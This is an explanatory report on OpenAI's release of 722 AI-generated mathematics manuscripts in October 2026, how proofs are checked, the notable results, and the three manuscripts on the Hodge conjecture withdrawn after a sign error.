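# OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts and the withdrawals that followed

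## What happened, and how is a proof normally checked?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased AI models. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 open problems, and no outside expert had refereed them. OpenAI withdrew three the next day, leaving 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript had broken its argument and a construction that the other two used.

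Three of the 722 papers, a small share, were withdrawn within a day. Human mathematicians withdraw papers too, but a day is very little time to find errors in mathematics, and the usual checks had hardly begun. Those checks are mostly social and slow, and they depend on the proof having an author who understands it.

### What a proof is, and how it fails

A proof is a sequence of statements that ends in the theorem. Each statement must be an axiom, a definition, a theorem already proved, or a logical consequence of earlier statements. If every step holds, the theorem is true, with no margin of error and no need for further evidence.

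That certainty depends on every step being correct. An experiment with one bad measurement may still support its conclusion, only more weakly, but one wrong step in a proof leaves everything that depends on it unproved. For example, suppose a = b and neither is zero. Multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab. Subtracting b² from both sides and factoring gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, so 2b = b and 2 = 1. Every step is valid except the cancellation, which divides by zero. The absurd conclusion reveals the mistake here, but the conclusion of a research paper is usually plausible to experts, so readers can't tell from it that a step on page 40 was wrong.

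A conclusion can be true even if its proof fails. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to fill in any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method of swapping colours failed. Heawood used part of that method to prove that five colours are enough, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, using a computer to work through the cases. When a proof is withdrawn, the problem is therefore open again, but someone may be able to repair the argument.

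Most proofs also take other results as given. A modern paper may cite dozens of earlier theorems without proving them again, and if one of those fails, everything that relied on it loses its support. Papers mostly rely on older work that people have read and used for years, but manuscripts released together on a single day can also rely on each other, when all of them are equally new and unread. Two of the three withdrawn manuscripts lost their support because they relied on results in the collection that failed.

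### Preprints, referees and Lean

Mathematicians usually make a paper public before a journal reviews it. Colleagues can read, use and challenge such a preprint at once. Only its authors vouch for it, but their word carries weight. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, lists the norms behind it: authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for the paper's contents. Mathematicians with important results also travel to give seminars and conference talks, where they answer questions. Seminars are a demanding test because a specialist in the audience can stop the speaker at any step that looks doubtful.

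Peer review comes next. The authors send the paper to a journal, and an editor asks one or more experts in the same area to referee it, normally unpaid and anonymously. The referees advise on whether the result is new, whether it is interesting enough for that journal, whether others can follow the text, and whether the proof is right. This is slow, and some long, technical papers take years, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

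Referees vary in how deeply they check correctness. A careful one rebuilds the argument, tries the intermediate results on examples, and takes extra care where the method has led to errors before. Few recompute every line, and most take the cited theorems on trust. Refereeing can work very well. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, one of the referees, Nicholas Katz, kept sending him questions about the manuscript. One question exposed a gap that Wiles took until September 1994 to repair, with Richard Taylor's help. But a journal also published Kempe's flawed proof. Publication in a journal means that a few competent people looked hard and found no fatal problem, which is good evidence of correctness but well short of a guarantee.

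Katz could write to Wiles with his questions. When a model has generated a proof, there may be nobody who can answer a referee's questions. AGMAI points out that AI can now produce arguments that the human who prompted it can't understand, verify or take responsibility for. In that case, the proof also hasn't had the check that normally comes first, an author's own conviction after months of work on the problem.

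A computer can also check every step of a proof if a person or a model writes it out in full in Lean, a programming language. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that people must still confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians set out to prove. Writing such proofs was “excruciatingly tedious” until very recently, according to Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), and most published mathematics has never been checked this way.

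### OpenAI's announcements from February to September 2026

OpenAI had announced mathematical results four times in 2026 before the October release, and it relied on a different combination of these checks each time.

In February, OpenAI took part in First Proof. According to Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, eleven mathematicians compiled ten research-level problems from their own unpublished work so that a model could not look up the answers. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted the attempts on 14 February. People were still fairly involved in the process. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts by hand. Human specialists judged the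 proofs. Six days after posting, OpenAI thought that at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Several others were still under review, and it had given up on its proof for problem 2, which it had at first believed.

The May result concerned a question of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Place n points in the plane and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart; how large can the count get? Erdős conjectured that it can grow only barely faster than n itself, and an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this. The company had some credibility to win back on Erdős problems in particular. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, had posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, when in fact it had found solutions that already existed, an episode that eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalled in reporting the new claim. (No proof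 needs to be wrong for that sort of mistake. A correct argument can still be old news, and catching this is also part of a referee's job.)

Other mathematicians then used the unit distance work. By the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five later papers inspired by that work, including one by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. Such follow-up work is an effective check, though nobody organises it. A mathematician who wants to apply a method to a new problem has to understand it first, and tends to notice if it doesn't work.

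On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. They included new upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and the construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory. The results came from an internal version of Astra, the model OpenAI released a month later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, the units of text it charges for. Staff and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

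SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that the release ran to 249 pages of manuscripts, with Lean proofs for all ten results and a “sorry” count of zero. Lean authors type “sorry” to mark a step as still unproved, so a count of zero means that no gaps remained in the formal proofs. A computer had verified the arguments before outside mathematicians had read them, which reversed the usual order of checking. The repository labelled the results as reviewed by AI agents, and peer review had not begun, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI kept to older practice in one respect, writing that its staff took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs, though it credited the mathematics itself to the model.

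The largest single result, on 8 September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million dollars for each. OpenAI's system proved that the speed can grow without limit in a finite time, for a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force.

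About 10,000 AI agents, copies of a new internal model working in parallel and messaging one another, found the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they took 88 hours from the launch of the first agents, exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, and that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean. Staff steered the work by moving agents to the most promising problem and passing useful ideas between groups. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, Quanta Magazine reported.

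OpenAI released the written proof and the Lean version together and said it would not claim the prize. Anyone could run the Lean file, so, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed, nobody had to take the company's word for the mathematics. A dispute with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster began at once over who deserved the credit, which the Lean file could not settle.

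### Why there were hundreds of results to publish at once

The Navier–Stokes model had been in training only since 28 August, and OpenAI kept giving it open problems. By 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing ones across most areas of mathematics, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company announced that these results existed before it published them, so a doctoral student three years into a problem could not tell whether OpenAI already had a solution.

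OpenAI had by then approached several prominent mathematicians about an external advisory board. They preferred to set up their own body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join (AGMAI, *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. It can advise any AI company but has no power to make decisions at any of them. Some mathematicians evidently doubted its independence, since Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, complained of a “torrent of misinformation” within a day of the announcement. Hairer granted that the impetus had come from OpenAI, which was responding to a critical statement by mathematicians titled *A Severe Misalignment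 of AI in Mathematics*. But he said that members took no money and, apart from confidentiality, had signed nothing that limited what they could say in public.

AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on what to do with the backlog. It asked the mathematical community and received more than 600 replies. In its recommendations of 29 September, AGMAI first asked AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If labs already had significant results, it wanted them to release those results responsibly and as soon as possible. It said that a paper some mathematician fully understands should take the traditional route of preprint, journal and talks. For papers that nobody yet understood, it set out separate steps and did not make peer review a condition of release. One week later, OpenAI posted the collection and wrote in *Sharing AI progress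 in mathematics* that it had drawn on this advice.

The release was so large because results had piled up while OpenAI worked out how to publish them, and because producing them had come to take little computing. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Navier–Stokes had taken thousands of agents, but Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average one used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted a move “from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance”, in a remark that Axios' *AI is changing math* quoted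 in early September. The release came only 39 days after the model's training began. If that model wrote all 722 manuscripts, it averaged more than eighteen a day, while a journal can spend years on one.

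## What did OpenAI release, and how was it produced?

OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts in a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Each manuscript looks like an ordinary research paper, with a title, an abstract and a date. OpenAI grouped them into 372 result families, each on one problem or a few closely linked ones, and added an overview that lists the families by number.

A family has about two manuscripts on average. Family 102, for example, contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and separate manuscripts on the limits of efficient computation for several standard problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science families and some others, counts 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. These two fields make up about a fifth of the release. The rest is in number theory,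 topology, mathematical physics and other fields.

The problems vary widely in importance. TechSpot reported that some results bear on three of the five Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. Another manuscript is about a game related to noughts and crosses, in which the first player tries to fill a snake-shaped set of six squares. It reports a win in 21 moves.

The repository also holds Lean files for many of the results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 top-line results across the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. OpenAI warned in the README, the repository's introductory page, that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that “some of the unformalized results could have issues”. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had taken responsibility for the correctness of all ten of its manuscripts.

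According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said it would fix problems quickly and keep every earlier version public, and it gave each manuscript a citation block, a ready-made reference for other authors to copy. Files on GitHub can change, so anyone who builds on a manuscript needs to be able to say which version they used.

Many of the manuscripts were very new. The one on the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September, and several others are dated in the last two days before the release. These dates may show when the model wrote up a proof rather than when it found the proof, since OpenAI said it already had more than 100 results by 21 September. But nobody could have read the latest manuscripts closely before they went online.

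The collection has grown since October. On 23 November OpenAI added a proof that VP and VNP are different, which is an algebraic version of the conjecture that P and NP are different. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic, a rival AI company, had released its own proof that VP and VNP are different earlier that day.

### About 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each

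OpenAI posed the roughly 4,000 problems while evaluating the model, usually by giving one prompt to one agent, and then chose which results to release based on how significant it judged them. The model may therefore have solved other problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an outside analysis published four days after the release, estimates very roughly that the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. At that rate, all 372 results together took 0.4 to 7.4 billion tokens, compared with about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes alone. Even if the model had used as many tokens on each of the 4,000 problems, including the failures, the total would have been 4 to 80 billion, still less than for Navier–Stokes.

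Constantin reports that two results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, explained below, and a person edited its write-up to make it easier to read. The other proves the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. The full Hodge conjecture is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Leech and colleagues plausibly inferred from the remark about the zeta result that it had needed far more than three hours of computing. The two results are among the most prominent in the collection, but because they were exceptions to the procedure, they are weak evidence of what the model can do from a single prompt.

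### What the success rate measures

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. The 4,000 is approximate, and the 372 families that OpenAI published include many that make progress on a problem without solving it.

The 9.3% is the share of attempts that led to a published result. It is also different from accuracy, which is the share of published results that are correct. If all 372 results are right, the accuracy is 100%. If 37 are wrong, the accuracy falls to 90%, but the success rate only falls from 9.3% to 8.4%. A model that solves few problems can still be very reliable if it recognises when it has failed. OpenAI has not disclosed how often the model presented a proof that OpenAI then rejected, which would help in judging this.

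Leech and colleagues found the rate extremely impressive but noted that it was well below the 45% they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. At 45%, the model would have solved 1,800 of the 4,000 problems. The rate may be lower because these problems were harder on average, because OpenAI left out many solutions it thought unimportant, or because the two announcements counted success differently. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a list of the problems, so the drop is not good evidence that the model got worse or that the earlier figure was inflated.

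The only figure for how many problems OpenAI tried to get its ten August results is a rumour. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, noted on the day of the release that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Three weeks later, in *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), passed on word that OpenAI had tried something like 500 problems in all. He did not know how much of an insider his source was but thought the number was in the range one would expect.

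If the rumour is right, the August rate was 2%, and the October rate was almost five times as high. But a reader replied to Calegari with a second rumour, that OpenAI also had plenty of unreleased results at the time, in which case there were more than ten successes. The number of failures also affects what the August results cost. OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 was for the tokens “needed to find solutions to these problems”, as Zvi quotes it in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If OpenAI spent as much per problem on 500 problems, the whole search cost about $100,000, which would still be cheap for ten results of this kind.

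### Full solutions, special cases and counterexamples

According to Leech and colleagues, the manuscripts claim to fully solve 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and to settle special cases of another 27% (about 100). The proof for CM abelian varieties is a special-case result, because it establishes the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects and leaves the general question open.

These percentages describe what the manuscripts claim, and they give every problem the same weight, even though a special case of the Hodge conjecture matters more than a complete solution to most other problems. Leech and colleagues counted apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models had drawn up that ranking, so it is at best a loose guide to what mathematicians care about. They also judged at least three results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous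 prize in mathematics.

They counted 78 counterexamples, or 21%. A counterexample disproves a general claim by showing one case where it fails. For example, the Polish mathematician Karol Borsuk asked in the 1930s whether every bounded shape in d dimensions can be cut into d + 1 pieces that are all smaller across than the original. Mathematicians knew that the answer is no in 64 dimensions, and according to one of the manuscripts, it is also no in nine.

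The share of counterexamples matters because a computer can sometimes find one by searching through a very large number of candidates, with little understanding of why the claim fails. A proof that something holds in every case needs an argument that covers infinitely many cases at once. Most of the release consists of general arguments, so a talent for search can't explain it. (Many counterexamples also take real insight to construct, so even the 78 are not all the product of search.)

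### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI did not release the model, although it said it was working towards releasing it responsibly. Other researchers therefore can't test whether it solves the same problems again or ask it to explain a step. Many mathematicians objected to this.

OpenAI also withheld most of the record of how the model worked. Constantin notes that AGMAI had asked AI labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave an average computing cost. According to Leech and colleagues, it published prompts for only ten proofs, each with a summary of the model's reasoning. The Unique Games family is one of the ten. OpenAI labelled the summaries “reasoning traces”, which Leech and colleagues called spurious because a trace would be the reasoning itself, not a compressed account of it.

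The full reasoning would help people understand a proof, because a finished paper usually leaves out the ideas that its author tried and dropped. Human authors can describe these in conversation, but for the other 362 families, mathematicians have only the finished text.

OpenAI did not publish the failures. About 3,600 of the 4,000 problems have no result in the collection. Mathematicians could use a list of the failures to see which problems a very strong model could not solve, which would help them choose what to work on. The list would also show whether the model does much better in some fields than in others. Without it, a mathematician whose problem is missing from the repository can't tell whether the model failed at it, OpenAI never posed it, or OpenAI solved it and left it out.

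### A zero-free strip for the Riemann zeta function

The result that drew the most attention concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula gives a good estimate of how many there are below any number x. The hard question is how far off the estimate can be.

The answer depends on the Riemann zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, it is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The inputs where the function equals zero are called its zeros. Apart from a well-understood set, they all have a real part between 0 and 1, so they lie in a vertical strip on a graph. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros in the strip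 lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and that region got narrower further up. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Since the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

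It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the formula by at most about x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to about x^(1/2). For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Leaving aside slowly growing factors, the new theorem limits the error in that count to about 10³⁵, or one part in a thousand, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10²⁰. The theorem is much weaker than the full hypothesis, but no earlier theorem had bounded the error by x raised to a fixed power below 1.

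The manuscript proves the same for Dirichlet L-functions, which are functions related to the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. This also rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that number theorists had worked around for decades because they couldn't prove that none exist.

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human with this proof would get an instant Fields Medal, TechSpot reported. Tim Santens had considered such a theorem “complete science fiction”, according to *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of mathematicians' first responses. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari's comment that “no one ever imagined” anyone would prove it “without also getting RH”, the Riemann hypothesis itself. People had expected any idea strong enough to clear part of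 the strip to clear all of it.

The record lasted 45 days, until the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that models from Anthropic had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which puts the zeros of both the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions on the centre line. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. It implies OpenAI's weaker October theorem, though Aaronson thought that theorem already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. OpenAI's 199-page paper is also much easier for people to study than the Lean code, so its method may remain useful for longer than its theorem.

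### The Unique Games Conjecture

Many practical problems involve finding the best arrangement out of a huge number. In Max-Cut, the task is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. People therefore settle for approximations. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast algorithm that always gets at least about 87.8% of the best possible number of links. Nobody found a fast algorithm with a better guarantee or could show that none exists.

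In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would explain this. It concerns networks in which every point needs one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, you can easily find it by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules outwards, and starting again with another colour if they conflict. But if even the best colouring breaks one rule in a hundred, this method soon runs into contradictions. Khot conjectured that it is then NP-hard even to tell a network where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from one where every colouring breaks nearly all of them.

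The OpenAI manuscript proves this by giving a fast procedure that turns any logical formula of a standard type, called 3SAT, into a coloured network of this kind. If some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, then some colouring obeys at least 99% of the rules, and if no choice does, then no colouring obeys more than 1%. The proof also works for any other fixed percentages, however close to 100 and 0. A fast way to tell the two kinds of network apart would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT, which is NP-hard.

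Since 2002, computer scientists had proved many theorems that assumed the Unique Games Conjecture. Those theorems now hold without that assumption. One of them is that the Goemans–Williamson algorithm is the best possible for Max-Cut, unless every NP-hard problem has a fast solution. For Max-Cut and several other problems, the family also contains direct proofs that don't rely on the conjecture, so an error in the main manuscript would not invalidate those results.

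Many experts had thought the conjecture was false. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had always believed it and had worked towards a proof for many years, read the manuscript on the first evening. In messages published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz described a strange recursive construction unlike the codes that researchers had tried before. These codes spread information over many positions so that a few random checks reveal errors. The manuscript was so badly written that Moshkovitz couldn't read it without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and the key properties of one component were scattered over the paper, so Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra to put them together. The family has a Lean proof, so the trouble was with understanding the argument. OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

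### L = BPL

The third example is about whether random choices help a computer with very little memory. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the size of the input. For a maze with a million rooms, that is enough to store a few room numbers of 20 binary digits each, but far too little to list the rooms already visited. BPL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with equally little memory if it may also toss coins and make occasional errors.

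The maze shows why coins might help. To find out whether a path leads from one room to another, a computer can choose a door at random each time, remembering only the current room, the target and the number of steps so far. If a path exists and the corridors run both ways, it will almost certainly reach the target after enough steps. Without coins, it needs a systematic way to explore the maze that doesn't require remembering where it has been. Omer Reingold found one for this problem in 2005. For BPL problems in general, the best methods without coins still needed more memory, roughly the logarithm to the power 3/2.

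OpenAI's manuscript proves that L and BPL are equal. Any problem that a computer can solve with random coin flips and logarithmic memory, it can also solve without the coin flips, using at most a constant factor more memory. Aaronson wrote that nobody had seriously doubted this, although a group of researchers had concentrated on proving it. The theorem therefore changed fewer minds than the one on Unique Games. Its method is more valuable than the result, because a general way to remove randomness from small-memory algorithms may help with the better-known question of whether P = BPP, the corresponding question about running time.

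### New ideas and practical uses

It will take months to find out whether the proofs contain important new ideas or mostly combine existing techniques, according to the Scientific American report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Early evidence is mixed. Moshkovitz found the code in the Unique Games proof completely new. The zeta manuscript introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by striking out multiples, but Leech and colleagues report that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, appeared in the solutions to two very different problems. He still called both solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also get many of their best results by applying known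 tools where nobody had thought to try them.

In an update to his post on 9 October, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct applications of the results. One manuscript gives a faster Fourier transform, an operation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly, and breaks a barrier from the 1960s. But it only reduces a factor of log n in the running time to log n to the power of about 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that saves less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson expected practical uses to come later, from people who understood the papers' ideas and could apply them to other problems.

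## What was wrong with the three withdrawn papers?

All three withdrawn manuscripts claimed special cases of the Hodge conjecture. “Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds” contained a sign error. The model gave an operation the sign +1 where the manuscript's own convention required −1. With the correct sign, a count that had to be zero was not zero. As a result, a construction failed that the other two manuscripts, “Algebraicity of Kuga–Satake Correspondences for K3 Surfaces” and “The rational Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces”, had also used, as Retraction Watch reported from OpenAI's announcement.

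### What the Hodge conjecture asks

The equation x² + y² = 1 describes a circle. Systems of polynomial equations in more unknowns describe more complicated shapes, called algebraic varieties. The unknowns are usually complex numbers. Since a complex number has two parts, a variety with d complex dimensions has 2d real ones. An elliptic curve, for example, has one complex dimension and looks like the surface of a doughnut. You can make one by gluing each side of a parallelogram to the opposite side.

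A variety contains many smaller shapes, and topologists sort these into classes. Two shapes are in the same class if you can bend and stretch one into the other (the exact rule is a little looser), so a class only describes how a shape wraps around the holes of the variety. Some of these shapes are algebraic, meaning that polynomial equations define them within the variety. Most classes contain no algebraic shape, and the Hodge conjecture is a proposed way to tell which classes come from algebraic shapes.

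For example, the pairs of points with one from each of two elliptic curves form a variety with four real dimensions and six independent classes of surfaces. Fixing the first point and letting the second move gives one algebraic surface, and fixing the second gives another. If the curves are unrelated, the class of every algebraic surface is a combination of these two. If the curves are the same, the pairs (p, p) form a third independent surface. If that curve also comes from a square, a quarter turn of the square maps the curve to itself, and pairing each point with its image gives a fourth. At most four independent classes are algebraic, and those beyond the first two come from symmetry.

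The British mathematician William Hodge knew a test that every algebraic shape passes. Calculus on a variety uses each complex coordinate z alongside its mirror image z̄, and a class splits into components according to how many of each they involve. For an algebraic shape, the two numbers are always equal. A class with this balance is a Hodge class. In 1950 Hodge proposed the converse: every Hodge class is a combination of classes of algebraic shapes. The combination may have fractions as coefficients, hence the word “rational” in one of the withdrawn titles. (With whole numbers alone, the statement is false, as Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed in 1961.)

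A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026), compares a Hodge class to a texture in a high-dimensional space and the algebraic shapes to a recipe for it. Showing that a class is algebraic is the hard part because someone usually has to construct the shapes, whereas testing whether it is a Hodge class is mostly linear algebra.

Solomon Lefschetz proved the conjecture in 1924 for shapes one complex dimension smaller than the variety. His proof covers the pairs of elliptic curves and is enough to settle the conjecture for every variety with up to three complex dimensions. Mathematicians had no general method for constructing the shapes in varieties with four or more dimensions, so they worked on families of varieties with extra structure. The withdrawn manuscripts concerned two of these families.

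### From abelian varieties to K3 surfaces

Abelian varieties generalize elliptic curves to higher dimensions. You take a box with 2g real dimensions and glue each face to the opposite face. If polynomial equations can describe the result, it is an abelian variety with g complex dimensions. An abelian eightfold has eight complex dimensions, or 16 real ones.

In 1977 André Weil pointed to Hodge classes on some abelian varieties that no known algebraic shapes accounted for. These varieties have an even number of complex dimensions and an unusual symmetry that acts, for example, like multiplication by √−3 in half of the complex directions and by −√−3 in the other half. The symmetry creates additional Hodge classes, called Weil classes, much as the quarter turn did for the square elliptic curve. On an eightfold, the classes in the middle dimension form a 12,870-dimensional space, and the Weil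 classes take up only two of those dimensions. Weil thought they were a good place to look for a counterexample to the Hodge conjecture.

They have also been the main obstacle to proving it for abelian varieties. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026) recounts how Tankeev, and later Moonen and Zarhin, showed that the conjecture holds for all abelian varieties of up to five dimensions if the Weil classes on fourfolds are algebraic. Markman then proved the conjecture for fourfolds. The withdrawn eightfolds manuscript claimed that Weil classes are also algebraic in eight dimensions, for varieties that meet a further technical condition called “split”.

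K3 surfaces are a different family. They have two complex dimensions, and a standard example is the set of nonzero solutions of x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ + w⁴ = 0, where proportional solutions count as the same point. On a K3 surface, unlike on a doughnut, you can shrink every loop to a point. Lefschetz's theorem settles the Hodge conjecture for a single K3 surface, but not for the product of two, which has four complex dimensions and whose points are pairs with one point from each surface.

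The Kuga–Satake correspondence connects the two families. In 1967 Michio Kuga and Ichiro Satake found a way to build an abelian variety from the classes on a K3 surface. The usual recipe starts from 21 of the surface's 22 independent classes of two-dimensional shapes and gives an abelian variety with 2¹⁹, or 524,288, complex dimensions. The method uses only linear algebra and doesn't provide equations that relate points of the surface to points of the abelian variety. If the Hodge conjecture is true, such equations exist, because the link between the surface and the abelian variety is a Hodge class on a larger variety made from both. The Kuga–Satake manuscript claimed to prove that the equations exist for K3 surfaces.

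If the Kuga–Satake correspondence is algebraic, as predicted, mathematicians can use it to study Hodge classes on a product of two K3 surfaces. Such a class describes a relation between the classes of the two surfaces. Mathematicians can carry that relation over to abelian varieties, look for algebraic shapes there, and bring them back. This is a natural route to the claim in the third title, and it explains why a construction on abelian eightfolds could matter for two manuscripts about K3 surfaces.

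### The sign error

The fullest account of the error is 网易's *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal NetEase that goes through OpenAI's withdrawal notices. The eightfolds manuscript's construction relied on a classical theorem that applies only if a certain count, the stabilization trace, is zero. The manuscript calculated this count by adding positive and negative contributions, which cancelled because at a key point it gave a type of geometric operation the sign +1. Under the manuscript's own convention, the sign should have been −1, and the contributions would not have cancelled.

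As a simplified illustration, suppose the operation contributes n multiplied by its sign, and the rest of the count comes to −n. If the sign is +1, the total is −n + n = 0, and the theorem applies. If the sign is −1, the total is −n − n = −2n, which is zero only when n is zero.

In many theorems in geometry, whether an object exists depends on whether a count is zero. A well-known example is combing the hair on a ball. If you comb it from the north pole down to the south pole, it lies flat except at the poles, where it has no direction. Each of these bad points gets a number, which is how many times the hair's direction turns anticlockwise as you walk once anticlockwise around the point. You can recomb the hair so that no bad points remain if, and only if, the numbers add up to zero. Here the direction turns once anticlockwise around each pole, so both numbers are +1, the total is 2, and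 you can't comb the ball flat. It would be easy to give the south pole −1 by mistake, because the hair points inwards there and outwards at the north pole, and the total would then wrongly be zero.

The comparison with hair is imperfect. In the hair theorem, a total other than zero proves that no flat combing exists. Many theorems work in only one direction, so they guarantee an object when the count is zero but don't settle whether one exists when it isn't. OpenAI said only that the manuscript had not established the construction, not that the construction was impossible.

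Correcting the line where the model wrote +1 instead of −1 would not have fixed the manuscript, because the later argument also used the wrong value. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an AI-generated news summary on a Chinese finance site, reports an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't repair it. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts in the same update, so its decision to withdraw these three suggests that it had no quick repair for the construction.

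Sign errors are easy to make because many signs in geometry depend on a convention. One book may count anticlockwise rotation as positive and another as negative, so an author who combines correct formulas from both can end up with a wrong sign. Nobody has said whether this happened in the eightfolds manuscript. A reader can't find a sign error just by looking at the line that contains it, since +1 is a reasonable value. The reader has to recompute the sign from the definition.

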